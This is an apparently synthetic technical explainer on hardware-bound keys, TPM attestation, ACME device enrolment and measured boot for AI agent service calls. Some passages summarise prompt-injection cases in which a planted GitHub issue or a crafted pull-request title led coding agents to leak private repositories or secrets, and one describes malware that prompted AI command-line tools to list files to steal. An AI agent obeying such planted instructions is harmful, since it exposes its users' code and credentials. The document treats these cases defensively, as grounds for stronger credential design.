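# Hardware-bound credentials and hardware attestation for service-to-service calls in AI systems

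## How services identify themselves, and how their credentials are stolen

A hardware-bound credential is a cryptographic key that a program can use only through one piece of hardware, such as a security chip in a server, and cannot copy out in usable form. In hardware attestation, hardware signs evidence about a machine, its software or a key, and another party can check that evidence. Engineers use the two together to protect service-to-service calls, which are requests that one program sends to another over a network with no person present to type a password.

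AI systems depend on service-to-service calls. An agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, calls a model server whenever it needs the model's next step, and it also calls databases, code hosts and other services. Each service has to decide whether to accept the caller, and it often does so by checking an API key, a fixed secret string that the caller sends with every request. Anyone who steals the key can use it too. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures showing that 45.6% of organizations run their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as an identity in its own right.

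### One call, step by step

Consider an example system with three services. An agent service runs on machine A. A model server, which holds a language model and answers prompts, runs on machine B. An issuer, which signs certificates or tokens for other services, runs on a third machine, the issuing host.

A call between A and B relies on public-key cryptography. A service generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it can share with anyone. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot feasibly produce one, and the check fails if even one character of the message changes. A certificate is an issuer's signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name. A token is a short piece of data that a caller presents with a request. In this example, it contains the caller's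 name, the intended receiver, some permissions and an expiry time, all signed by the issuer.

The call then goes like this:

1. The agent service asks the issuer for a token and sends evidence of what it is, for instance a signed document that the cloud platform placed on machine A.
2. The issuer checks the evidence against its rules, writes a token that lets the agent service call the model server for the next hour, and signs it with its private key.
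3. The agent service opens an encrypted connection to machine B. The model server proves its own identity with a certificate and the matching private key. The agent service sends the prompt, with the token in a header of the request.
4. The model server, which is the receiver here, checks the token's signature with the issuer's public key, then checks the receiver's name, the permissions and the expiry time. If everything passes, it runs the model and returns the answer.

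In step 3, the model server proves that it holds a private key, while the agent service only presents a token. (Under mutual TLS, or mTLS, both sides prove their identity with certificates.) The token is a bearer credential, which works for whoever holds it. Machine B can check that the token is valid, but not which machine sent it. An engineer can test for this by copying the token to another machine that can reach B and sending the same request from there. If B answers, the token is a bearer credential.

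For example, Anthropic's documentation page *Authentication* describes a static API key for its Claude models, which the caller sends as a bearer token, and a short-lived alternative. The company made the alternative generally available in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the customer's identity provider first signs an identity token for the calling program. The program sends this token to Anthropic, which checks the signature and the customer's rules and returns its own access token. The program then sends the access token with every request. The access token lasts 3,600 seconds by default, and the client library starts trying to replace it two minutes before it expires.

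Two problems can remain even with federation. The first is a long-lived secret earlier in the chain. In Anthropic's example, a thief with a static cloud credential that can produce identity tokens could keep obtaining short-lived tokens indefinitely. The second is an old API key left in the program's environment. The client library uses that key and ignores the federation settings, so a team can wrongly believe it has migrated. Anthropic recommends a status command that shows which credential the library is using. The migration is complete once the command shows the federated credential and someone has deleted the old key.

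### Where a key can live

The agent service could sign something with a private key instead of presenting a string, but that helps only if the key is harder to steal than the string. *Protecting Auth Tokens* (2023), a post on the blog text/plain by a former product manager for Microsoft's Edge browser, describes a case where it wasn't. Chromium, the open-source code Edge is built on, originally had a scheme that tied login cookies to a secret for each site. It kept the secrets in a plain file beside the cookie database, so malware that could read the cookies could also read the secrets.

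The remedy in the post is hardware. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip or firmware component that keeps keys and records what software a machine started. A hardware security module (HSM) is a hardened device that stores keys and performs operations with them. A program sends data to either one and gets a signature back, while the private key stays inside. A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates, so the key may sit in ordinary program memory, but the host's operator and operating system cannot read it.

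### Attacker positions and harms

How much this helps depends on what the attacker can already do. Four attacker positions cover the cases that matter for machine A, and the same four apply to machine B and the issuing host.

| Position | What the attacker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Influence over what an agent reads | A web page or bug report with instructions meant for the model |
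| Ordinary user | Code running on the host under an ordinary account, possibly the agent service's own | The install script of a malicious software package |
| Administrator | Control of the host's operating system | A stolen administrator login |
| Hardware | Physical access to the machine | A technician who can attach equipment to the board |

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a design for giving agents hardware-bound keys. It considers close equivalents of the steering and ordinary-user positions, but excludes administrators of developer machines and physical attacks on secure hardware. Those exclusions are reasonable for a laptop but less so for a rented server, where the provider's staff may have both administrator access and physical access to the hardware.

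The attacker can then do three kinds of harm. The most familiar is copying a credential off machine A and using it from somewhere else, possibly long after losing access to A.

An attacker can also use a credential without stealing it, by getting the agent service to make the call. Ganesan lists a 2025 case in which somebody planted instructions in an issue on a public GitHub repository. An agent that read the issue copied content from the user's private repositories into a publicly visible pull request. Locking the key in a TPM would have made no difference, because the agent itself was making the requests. Otsuka and colleagues note more generally that workload identity, the kind of credential that identifies a running program, authenticates a process but does not guarantee what the process will do next.

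Forging is the rarest of the three and has the widest reach. An attacker with the issuer's private key can sign tokens in the name of any service, and every receiver that trusts the issuer will accept them. Machine B cannot tell such a token from a legitimate one because the signature is valid. In 2023, the group known as Storm-0558 forged tokens this way with a stolen Microsoft signing key.

An attacker who can only steer an agent can still cause serious harm. In a 2026 incident that Ganesan lists as "Comment and Control", attackers with only this ability used a crafted pull-request title to hijack several coding agents, which then leaked repository secrets. The attackers could obtain the secrets because the agents' environment contained them and the agents could read and disclose them.

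### What thieves have taken

In a large, well-documented theft in August 2025, an attacker used a single bearer credential, a publishing token for npm (the main public registry of JavaScript packages), to release eight malicious versions of the build tool Nx, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 6,700 Private Repositories Made Public in Nx Supply Chain Attack*. Installing one of these versions ran a script that searched the developer's files and environment variables for tokens, API keys and private keys, then uploaded the results to a public GitHub repository with "s1ngularity" in its name.

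GitGuardian, which monitors GitHub for leaked secrets, found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories linked to the Nx s1ngularity attack (*The Nx s1ngularity Attack*, 2025). It counts each of these repositories as one compromised system, and later accounts repeat the figures as 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. The most common secrets were for GitHub, npm, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI, and about half still worked when GitGuardian checked.

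The malware also prompted AI command-line tools such as Claude and Gemini, where it found them installed, to write a list of files worth stealing. It tried this on 366 systems, but only 95 of the tools wrote the list. GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to refusals by the models. Some tools did explicitly refuse, but a tool without a working login would also have failed to write the list.

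Copying a credential is so damaging because the attacker can then use it without the victim's machine. On August 28, a day after the uploads, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories, which contained another 82,901 secrets, 11,168 of them valid. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* describes the same sequence, but SecurityWeek reports Wiz's count as just over 6,700, so the scale of this phase is uncertain. GitGuardian thinks the attackers very likely worked only through GitHub's API.

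A few weeks later, a worm named Shai-Hulud automated the whole cycle. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports that it had compromised over 500 npm packages by September 23, 2025. The worm searched each machine for GitHub tokens and cloud API keys and sent them to its operator. NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) explains that it spread by logging in to npm as the developer whose machine it had infected and tampering with further packages. The npm registry accepted the login because the token was valid.

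The attacks continued after tokens were revoked and packages cleaned up. NCSC New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) reported almost 500 more affected packages in November. A variant called ChainDrop appeared in August 2026. Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) reported over 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cited the figure of over 1,300 from researchers at the security firm Aikido. By September the worm was checking 469 locations for credentials, including AI tools' configuration files, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026). In October it appeared in a release of the npm package tensorlake.

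AI tool configurations are worth searching because they can hold the secrets that agents use to connect to other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard way for an AI application to fetch data and take actions through outside services. An MCP server is a small program that sits between the application and one of these services. It usually handles the login to the service, as Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* notes, so it needs a secret. In the running example, the agent service on machine A might use one MCP server to query a database and another to read a code repository, each with its own secret.

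Most MCP servers receive those secrets through command-line arguments or environment variables, often from a configuration file on the same machine. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. Code running with ordinary user privileges can typically read all three sources.

The standard figures on MCP come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), by the security company Astrix. Astrix collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to read their README files. About 88% of servers needed credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without handing over a long-lived secret. Among servers that used API keys, 79% took them from environment variables.

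These estimates are rough. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers, which leaves a sample nearer 3,600. Skverer doubts the 88%, and the model classified 26.4% of servers as "unknown" even though they mentioned credentials. A README also gives developers instructions that a careful company may not follow in production. Still, the gap between 53% and 8.5% is wide enough that static secrets would probably remain the norm after any plausible correction. Ganesan cites a separate survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid.

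Astrix offers a tool that fetches the secret from a vault when the MCP server starts and puts it into the server's environment variables. This keeps the secret out of files and lets a team replace it regularly without touching each machine. But the running server still holds a bearer credential in its environment variables, which other code under the same account can often read.

### Anthropic's test for a control

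In May 2026 Anthropic published a guide to securing agents, which it announced in *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026). Zero trust is a school of security design that verifies every request, wherever it comes from, and assumes that an attacker is already inside. The guide arranges its controls in three tiers. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), from a company that sells access-control software, gives the fullest account of what the tiers require for service authentication:

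- The lowest tier asks for short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. Static API keys fall below it, even if a team replaces them on a schedule.
- The middle tier adds certificates and mTLS.
- The top tier asks for identities bound to an HSM or a TPM, together with attestation.

ForkLog's *Anthropic Advocates Zero Trust Approach for AI Agent Security* reports the same progression. Anthropic's announcement calls the tiers Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, but Pomerium calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, so "top tier" is the safer term. Pomerium describes the top tier as aspirational for most organizations and a baseline for those at the highest risk. According to the guide, each tier's requirements are likely to move down a tier over time.

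The tiers are based on a question to ask of any control, "does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" The reasoning is that AI gives attackers unlimited patience at almost no cost per attempt, so obstacles that used to wear people down stop working. This is slightly overstated, since attackers pay to run models, but it is broadly right for credential theft, where searching hundreds of file locations was never expensive. In *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, diffuser dismisses the guide as a commercial, saying it has no authors or sources, though ForkLog reports that it refers to US government standards.

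A better objection is that the guide does not apply its own test strictly enough. jc-aiwiki's *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, a set of notes on the guide, lists expiring tokens among the controls that pass, alongside hardware-bound credentials. Hardt (2026) disagrees in *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, arguing that a short-lived bearer token still works for whoever holds it, so expiry only shortens the time in which a thief can use it. Theft would be impossible with proof of possession, in which the caller shows that it holds a private key by signing something fresh with it, and the key cannot leave the hardware. Hardt has an interest here because he promotes a protocol built on signed requests, but he is correct about which credentials can be copied.

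Expiry helps more than he allows, though. GitGuardian puts the time from theft to misuse in the Nx attack at two to four hours, and the private repositories became public a day later. Tokens with a one-hour lifetime would have expired by then. But an hour is long enough for a worm that logs in with stolen credentials automatically.

Suppose such a worm reaches machine A through a malicious package and runs as an ordinary user, under the agent service's account. If the agent service has a static API key, the worm's operator can call the model server until somebody notices and revokes the key. A stolen one-hour token works for at most an hour, but the worm can send out a new one whenever the old one expires, for as long as it stays on the machine. If machine B requires a fresh signature from a key in A's TPM, the worm has nothing useful to send, but it can still request signatures from the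 TPM, as the agent service does, and make its calls from machine A.

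## Creating a key in hardware and enrolling the machine

To keep the worm on machine A from stealing a usable credential, the machine's owner has to put the agent service's private key somewhere that malware cannot copy it from. The issuer then has to confirm that the key is there before signing a certificate for it, a process engineers call enrolment.

### Where to keep the key

The simplest place to store a private key is a file. Any program that can read the file can copy the key, and so can anyone who obtains a backup of the disk. Files work on every machine, though, and signing with a software key is fast. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) measured about 1 millisecond per signature for a 2,048-bit software key using RSA, a common signature algorithm.

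Microsoft's KeyGuard gives a Windows machine better key protection at nearly the same speed. It keeps the private key in memory that the main operating system cannot read. The hypervisor, the software layer that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, sets this memory aside. An administrator of machine A can ask for signatures but should not be able to read the key. On a rented machine, the provider controls the layer underneath, so the customer still has to trust the provider.

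KeyGuard keys do not survive a reboot. *Detect dead KeyGuard keys and purge orphaned IMDSv2 mTLS certs on reboot* (Robbie-Microsoft, 2026) describes how this caused failures in Microsoft's login library. After a restart, the old certificate was still on disk and in date, but its private key was gone, so the library failed when it tried to open an mTLS connection with it. Sometimes the public half of the dead key also survived, so the problem could be detected only by attempting a trial signature, not by comparing public keys. The fix makes one trial signature per process, which takes about 1 to 3 milliseconds, and deletes the orphaned certificates whenever it creates a new key. In a test on Windows Server 2022, creating a key, attesting it, obtaining a credential and opening the connection took about 2.8 seconds in total. Automatic enrolment can therefore keep the delay after a reboot short,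 whereas manual enrolment causes an outage until somebody completes it.

A TPM protects keys better, because a properly created key never leaves it in readable form, even for an administrator. But signing on a TPM is slower. The RSA signature that took Sambrook and Sovio 1 millisecond in software took about 341 milliseconds on an Infineon TPM.

TPMs also differ physically. *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka et al., 2024), a study of 78 firmware versions, distinguishes separate chips on the circuit board, firmware running on the main processor, and dedicated hardware inside the processor package. A rented virtual machine usually has a virtual TPM, which the provider runs in software, rather than one of these to itself. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) reports that hardware TPMs are about ten times slower than virtual ones. But a virtual TPM protects a key only from the customer's own operating system, and the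 provider could in principle copy the key.

Microsoft builds a security chip called Azure Integrated HSM into every new Azure server, according to its *Enforcing trust and transparency* (2026). The chip generates, stores and uses keys internally, so they never appear in the memory of the host or virtual machine. Cloud HSMs traditionally sit elsewhere on the network, so a program must either make a network round trip for each operation or have the key released to it. Microsoft designed the local chip to avoid both.

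In April 2026 Microsoft said the chip would reach all customers of its V7 virtual machines within weeks. Microsoft says it engineered the chip to meet FIPS 140-3 Level 3, a US government standard that requires strong tamper resistance, but it links that statement to the government's list of modules still being validated. It has also published the firmware and an outside audit report. TPM makers offer much less to inspect. Their source code is not public, so Svenda and colleagues had to study the chips from the outside.

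A key in a confidential VM sits in ordinary program memory, so signing runs at normal processor speed. The machine needs a processor that supports confidential VMs, such as one with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX.

### Ranking the options

A receiver may want to accept some of these options and refuse others without learning the details of every vendor's hardware. For this purpose, Ganesan proposes four assurance levels as part of the Agent Authenticator design:

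- AL0 covers keys in software.
- AL1 covers keys in an operating system's key store without hardware isolation, and services that have only a cloud workload identity.
- AL2 covers keys in dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM, on a host whose other software is not isolated.
- AL3 covers keys in an environment such as a confidential VM, which also isolates the agent's code and records what that code is.

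An owner can then write a rule such as "publishing a package requires AL2 and human approval". Nobody has yet tested the scale in use, because Ganesan has published a design but no implementation. It works well enough for comparing the five options, though KeyGuard is hard to place on it. The hypervisor protects KeyGuard's keys better than an ordinary key store would, but no dedicated chip holds them, so AL1 is the cautious rating.

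| Place | Who can copy the key | Who can sign with it | Time per RSA signature | Availability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | Any program that can read the file | Anyone with a copy | About 1 ms | Every machine | AL0 |
| KeyGuard | Whoever controls the hypervisor | The service's account and administrators | About 1–3 ms | Windows machines that support it | AL1 |
| TPM | Nobody, barring a flaw or a physical attack | The service's account and administrators | About 341 ms on one chip | Most computers; virtual versions in clouds | AL2 |
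| Azure Integrated HSM | Nobody, barring a flaw or a physical attack | Authorized services on that server | Microsoft's announcements give no figure | Azure V7 virtual machines | AL2 |
| Confidential VM | Code inside the VM that can read the service's memory | The same code, and anyone with a copy | Ordinary processor speed | Certain AMD, Intel, Arm and Amazon platforms | AL3 |

A higher level does not always make the key harder to steal. AL3 protects better than AL2 against a hostile administrator or provider, but a worm or hostile package that runs inside the confidential VM under the agent service's account may be able to read the key from memory. A TPM at AL2 would only let that code request signatures.

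For machine A, where malicious packages are the most likely threat, a TPM or a built-in HSM is the sensible default. KeyGuard suits a Windows service that has to sign often. An owner who distrusts the provider needs a confidential VM and should still keep the key out of the program's memory if possible. Azure Integrated HSM supports TDISP, a standard for binding the chip securely to a confidential VM, which would give both kinds of protection.

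### How a TPM protects a key

A TPM has little storage, so it keeps most of its keys outside itself in encrypted form. *Trusted by Design*, Syynimaa's talk on how Windows protects login keys, describes the process. When a program asks for a new key, the TPM creates a key pair, encrypts the private key with a storage key and passes the result to the operating system, which saves it as a file. To sign data, the program loads the file into the TPM, which decrypts the private key internally, signs the data and returns only the signature.

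The keys form a tree. The storage root key is at the top and stays inside the TPM. It encrypts the keys directly below it, and each of those can encrypt further keys. The TPM has to load a parent key before it can load that key's children.

A copied key file is therefore useless on another machine, whose TPM has a different storage root key and cannot decrypt it. On Windows, according to Syynimaa, a local administrator can copy all the TPM-protected key files but can use them only with access to the original TPM. Without a TPM, the administrator can export the keys themselves and use them offline.

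The encryption protects the file but does not by itself forbid export. TPMs have a command, TPM2_Duplicate, for moving a key to another parent, which may be outside the TPM. Whether it works on a given key depends on attributes that the key's creator sets at the start. Three of them matter for a service key:

- `fixedTPM` means that the key can never leave this TPM.
- `fixedParent` means that the key cannot move to a different parent. Alone, it is too weak, because the parent itself might be exportable and take the key with it.
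- `sensitiveDataOrigin` means that the TPM generated the private key. Without it, somebody may have created the key elsewhere and kept a copy.

The agent service's key should have all three. Nobody can change the attributes afterwards, so a key with the wrong ones needs replacing.

Key creation can be slow and unreliable. Svenda and colleagues measured a median of about 2.1 seconds to generate a 2,048-bit RSA key on one of Microsoft's processor-integrated TPMs, similar to the time on some separate TPM chips. On the chip Sambrook and Sovio used, roughly one key-generation request in every 10 to 15 timed out. Enrolment software should allow for the delay and retry requests that time out.

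### Enrolling the machine, step by step

The issuer cannot inspect machine A directly, so a program there could create a key in a file, falsely report that the key is in a TPM and request a certificate. Enrolment uses a series of checks to prevent this and several related deceptions.

1. Machine A sends the certificate for its endorsement key. This is a key pair that identifies one TPM: the private half stays in the TPM, and the maker signs a certificate for the public half, as *PRA-TLS* (2026) explains. The issuer checks the maker's signature, which rules out a TPM that somebody has simulated in software. It also looks for the key in the owner's inventory, which rules out a genuine TPM in a stranger's machine. But certificates are public, so machine A could have copied this one from another machine.

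2. The TPM creates an attestation key, which it uses to sign statements about itself and its keys. The standard endorsement key can only decrypt, so it cannot do this job. The attestation key needs an attribute called `restricted`, which stops the TPM from using it to sign outside data that imitates one of the TPM's own statements. By checking for this attribute, the issuer rules out forged statements that software on machine A has slipped in for signing.

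3. The issuer performs credential activation. It encrypts a random secret so that only the TPM with the endorsement key from step 1 can recover it, and only if the attestation key from step 2 is loaded in that same TPM. Machine A returns the secret. This rules out a copied endorsement certificate, and it rules out an attestation key that exists only in software.

4. The TPM creates the service key, and the attestation key signs a statement that identifies the service key and includes a fresh value from the issuer. The issuer checks the signature and reads the service key's attributes. This rules out a service key in a file, an exportable service key and a replayed statement from an earlier enrolment.

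5. Machine A sends a certificate request, which contains the service's public key and a signature made with the matching private key. The issuer confirms that this is the key from step 4. A program on machine A can no longer swap in a different key at the last moment.

6. The issuer signs a certificate for the service key and sends it back. It takes the service's name from its own records and not from the request, so machine A cannot obtain a certificate in the name of the model server. The certificate contains no secret, and a thief gains nothing by copying it.

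In credential activation, the issuer chooses a secret *s* and a random seed *r*, then encrypts *r* with the endorsement key. It derives an encryption key *K* from *r* and *N*, where *N* is a cryptographic hash of the attestation key's public half and its attributes. It then encrypts *s* with *K* and adds an integrity code that covers *N* and the encrypted secret.

The TPM decrypts *r* with its endorsement key, computes *N* from the attestation key that is actually loaded, derives *K*, and releases *s* only if the integrity code is correct. An attacker with a copied endorsement certificate but no TPM cannot recover *r*. An attacker who has a real TPM but names a different key as the attestation key gets the wrong *N* and so the wrong *K*.

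An attacker might create a key in software, keep a copy and import the key into a genuine TPM, where activation would succeed. To prevent this, the issuer must require `fixedTPM` on the attestation key as well, because TPMs do not accept imported keys with that attribute set. Machine A cannot misreport the key's attributes because *N* covers them.

Each step relies on the one before it. Microsoft's *Key Attestation* describes activation as transferring trust from the endorsement key to the attestation key, which can then certify other keys in the same TPM. Steps 1 to 3 are needed only once per attestation key, while steps 4 to 6 are needed for every new service key.

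Machine A may need more than one attestation key if it deals with several organizations. tpm2-software (2020), the documentation of an open-source TPM project, describes using a separate attestation key for each party that checks the machine. Each party can then recognize a returning machine without learning its underlying identity. One key is enough within a single company's fleet, where the issuer is supposed to know every machine.

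Some machines arrive with part of this work done. *IDevID and IAK*, from the open-source attestation project Keylime, describes a device identity and an attestation key that the manufacturer creates in the factory. Both are meant to last for the life of the product. They identify the server, while an endorsement key identifies only the TPM, which on some boards is a removable module.

### What the maker's certificate is worth

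The whole sequence depends on the TPM maker. Svenda and colleagues found signs that makers had generated endorsement keys outside the chip for most of the separate TPM chips they examined. Makers do this openly, using an HSM in the factory, because generating keys on a small chip is slow. The issuer therefore has to trust the maker not to have kept a copy. Somebody with a copy could pass credential activation without any TPM and enrol a software key, though service keys already inside genuine TPMs would be safe.

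Flawed firmware is a more practical concern. On certain older Intel firmware TPMs, Svenda and colleagues could calculate a private key from just nine signatures, with no access to the machine. A later firmware version removed the flaw, but Intel did not publicly disclose it. After updating, the owner also has to replace any key that was already in use, because an attacker who saved old signatures can still calculate that key.

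An issuer therefore wants to know which firmware a TPM is running before trusting a key from it. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM specification, published guidance on this in *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025). An issuer that follows the guidance can record a trustworthy firmware version in the attestation key's certificate.

None of these checks covers the software that machine A started, which calls for measurements and quotes.

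### ACME device attestation

An owner with thousands of machines needs a standard way to enrol them. The main candidate is an extension of ACME, the Automatic Certificate Management Environment, which websites already use to obtain certificates automatically. A website proves to an ACME server that it controls a domain name. *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Device Attestation Extension* (Weeks, Mallaya and colleagues, 2026) specifies how a machine can instead prove which device it is and which key its hardware holds.

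Machine A first opens an ACME account. Weeks and colleagues recommend that a company's server accept new accounts only with a credential the company has already given the machine, which keeps strangers out. Machine A then orders a certificate for a hardware identifier, either its own serial number or that of its security chip.

The server replies with a random token of at least 128 bits. Machine A combines the token with a hash of its account key, and its hardware produces an attestation over the result. The server checks that the attestation comes from an authority it trusts, that it covers the right token and account, and that the device identifier matches the order. It also checks that the attested public key is the one in the certificate request. Together, these checks tie the certificate's key to one device.

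Some hardware vendors sign the attestation before the account key is available, and their formats cover only the token. The server can then verify that the attestation is fresh but not that it belongs to this account.

ACME does not replace credential activation. Weeks and colleagues deliberately leave the verification of each attestation format to other documents. The TPM format, which comes from the web login standard WebAuthn, requires the attestation key to have a certificate already. Some service must therefore carry out steps 1 to 3 before the remaining steps, which ACME standardizes.

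Two optional features need care. A server may offer alternatives to device attestation, and a machine needs to pass only one of the options. This helps during a rollout, when the owner wants to see how many machines can attest before making attestation compulsory. Until the owner removes the alternatives, however, an attacker can choose the weakest. The server may also put the hardware's serial number in the certificate. For mTLS between services, Weeks and colleagues advise using the service's logical name instead, because tying a certificate to a serial number makes it harder to replace the machine or move the service. The issuer can record the link between name and hardware separately.

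The extension is not yet a finished standard. An early revision was in last call, the final round of public comment, until February 12, 2026 (Weeks, Mallaya and Rajala, 2026). The steering group of the Internet Engineering Task Force opened another last call on May 4 for revision 3 (IESG, *Last Call*, 2026). By August 10 the draft had reached revision 10, which expires in February 2027. Some software already supports the extension, including the certificate server Smallstep CA, but the draft went through seven revisions in about three months, so it is worth checking which one a product implements. A companion draft, *Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Remote Attestation Identifier and Challenge Type* (Liu, Ounsworth and Richardson, 2026), would let the server request attestation evidence more generally.

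### How often to sign

If the agent service made 1,000 calls a second to the model server and signed each one with the key in its TPM, it would need 341 TPMs running continuously. Each signature takes 341 milliseconds, so one TPM could sign only about three calls a second. KeyGuard takes 1 to 3 milliseconds per signature, so it could sign about 330 to 1,000 calls a second one at a time, which would at best just keep up.

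The service avoids the problem by signing once per connection. When it opens an mTLS connection, it uses its private key to sign a value derived from that connection, and machine B checks the signature against the certificate. Both sides then protect everything they send with temporary keys that are fast to use. If the service keeps 20 connections open and replaces each one every hour, it needs only 20 signatures an hour for 3.6 million calls, which take about seven seconds of TPM time. Replacing the connections every ten minutes would raise that to 41 seconds an hour.

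Startup is the weak spot, since all 20 connections want a signature at once and the last one has to wait about seven seconds. Many separate programs sharing one TPM do much worse. Sambrook and Sovio had several agents sign at the same time on their Infineon chip, each with its own session:

| Agents signing at once | Mean time per request | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 seconds | 0 of 5 |
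| 5 | 6.0 seconds | 0 of 25 |
| 10 | 10.9 seconds | 1 of 50 |
| 20 | 31.1 seconds | 67 of 100 |

Even one agent took 1.3 seconds, far more than 341 milliseconds, probably because opening a session also takes time. With 20 agents, the TPM still worked correctly but was so slow that the agents' five-minute sessions ran out before their calls finished. Sambrook and Sovio note that a longer session limit or fewer agents per TPM would have helped. On machine A, one long-running program could also open the connections and share them among the agents.

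These times come from a single chip, but they are plausible for others. *Proof of Cloud* found that a hardware TPM took about 0.55 seconds to produce a quote and about 0.4 seconds to produce a plain signature. The speed of elliptic-curve signatures, a newer alternative to RSA, varies widely. Svenda and colleagues found that one line of Intel firmware was nearly ten times slower at them than the line numbered just before it. An owner should measure their own machines before deciding how many connections to open.

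The agent service can also sign with its TPM key just once per certificate. It uses the TPM key to obtain a one-hour certificate for a second key, which it keeps in memory and uses to open any number of connections. This suits a service that constantly connects to new receivers, but malware can copy the second key, just as it can copy a short-lived token. On Windows, keeping the second key in KeyGuard would avoid most of that risk while slowing the service only slightly.

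### Failures and tests

The most deceptive failure is a key that is in a TPM but can leave it. Svenda and colleagues needed private keys for their analysis, so they created every key with a policy that allowed duplication. They then called TPM2_Duplicate with no new parent and no encryption, and the TPM returned the private key in plaintext. Syynimaa also duplicated a key he had created with such a policy. If a setup script allows duplication for backups, the same command could extract machine A's key. The issuer catches this in step 4 if it checks the key's attributes as well as the signature.

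An issuer that fails to check the endorsement certificate will accept a TPM that exists only in software. An attacker who runs a TPM simulator and generates an endorsement key passes every later step, because the simulator follows the protocol correctly. The attacker can then read the supposedly hardware-bound key out of the simulator. An engineer can test for this by trying to enrol a simulated TPM, which the issuer should refuse at step 1.

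If the issuer checks the certificate but not the inventory, an attacker can buy an ordinary laptop, which contains a genuine TPM with a genuine certificate, and enrol it. The cryptography is valid and the key cannot be copied, but the machine belongs to the attacker. The owner should record each machine's endorsement key in the inventory on delivery, remove it when the machine is retired, and confirm that the issuer rejects a machine that has a genuine TPM but is not in the inventory.

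The last test checks whether the key is bound to machine A's hardware. An engineer signs something on machine A to confirm that the key file is the right one, then copies the file and the certificate to a second machine with a working TPM and the same software. The second machine should be able to create and use its own key but fail to load the copied one. If it can sign with the copied key, the key was never bound to the hardware. Without the signature on machine A and the new key on the second machine, a failure caused by a wrong path or a missing driver could be mistaken for success.

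Even an exportable key passes this test, because its file is still encrypted for the original TPM. The engineer should therefore go back to machine A, confirm that the key has `fixedTPM` and `fixedParent` set, and try to duplicate it. The TPM should return an error.

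## Attesting the software on a host

A hardware-bound key proves which hardware produced a signature, but not which software requested it. If an attacker replaces the kernel, the core of the operating system, on machine A, the service key is still in A's TPM and its certificate is still valid. The TPM still signs what the agent service sends it, so machine B continues to receive valid signatures. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about encrypted connections in general, noting that authenticating the other side establishes its network name but gives no assurance about its software or hardware.

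Host attestation addresses this. The machine records what it loads at startup, its hardware signs the record, and another party compares the record with what the owner approved.

### Measured boot

A server starts in stages. Firmware on the motherboard starts a boot loader, the boot loader starts the kernel, and the kernel starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next one before running it and sends that hash, called a measurement, to the TPM.

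The TPM keeps measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). A TPM has between 8 and 24 of these, each large enough for one hash, according to Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, a guide from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, and the TPM then calculates

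new value = H(old value ‖ new measurement)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means joining the two values end to end. The registers that record the boot sequence return to their starting value only when the machine restarts.

To show the effect, this example replaces H with arithmetic that can be done by hand. The register starts at 0. Each update multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits.

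| Step | Measurement | Register, approved software | Register, altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2. Boot loader | 86 (altered: 87) | 970 | 971 |
| 3. Kernel | 530 | 320 | 327 |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final value differs because it depends on everything that came before. It also depends on the order, so extending the kernel before the boot loader would give 984.

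The altered boot loader cannot remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the boot loader ran. With the toy formula, it could still report a false kernel measurement of 523 to bring the register back to 320. SHA-256 prevents this because nobody knows a feasible way to find a measurement that produces a chosen result.

Nothing measures the code that takes the first measurement, and the TPM cannot verify it, so the owner has to trust it. If an attacker controls that code, no later measurement can be trusted. Fedorkow and colleagues list unchangeable firmware, signed updates and vendor-specific hardware checks as ways to protect it.

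A real boot has many more steps. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* lists 136 measurements from one Intel machine running Ubuntu. By convention, the register PCR 0 covers the firmware, PCR 4 the boot loader and PCR 7 the rules for which boot loaders may run. Boot measurements cover settings as well as programs, because an attacker could otherwise switch off a kernel protection without altering a program. For example, systemd, which manages startup on most Linux systems, measures its boot loader's configuration file and any options that someone passes to the kernel explicitly.

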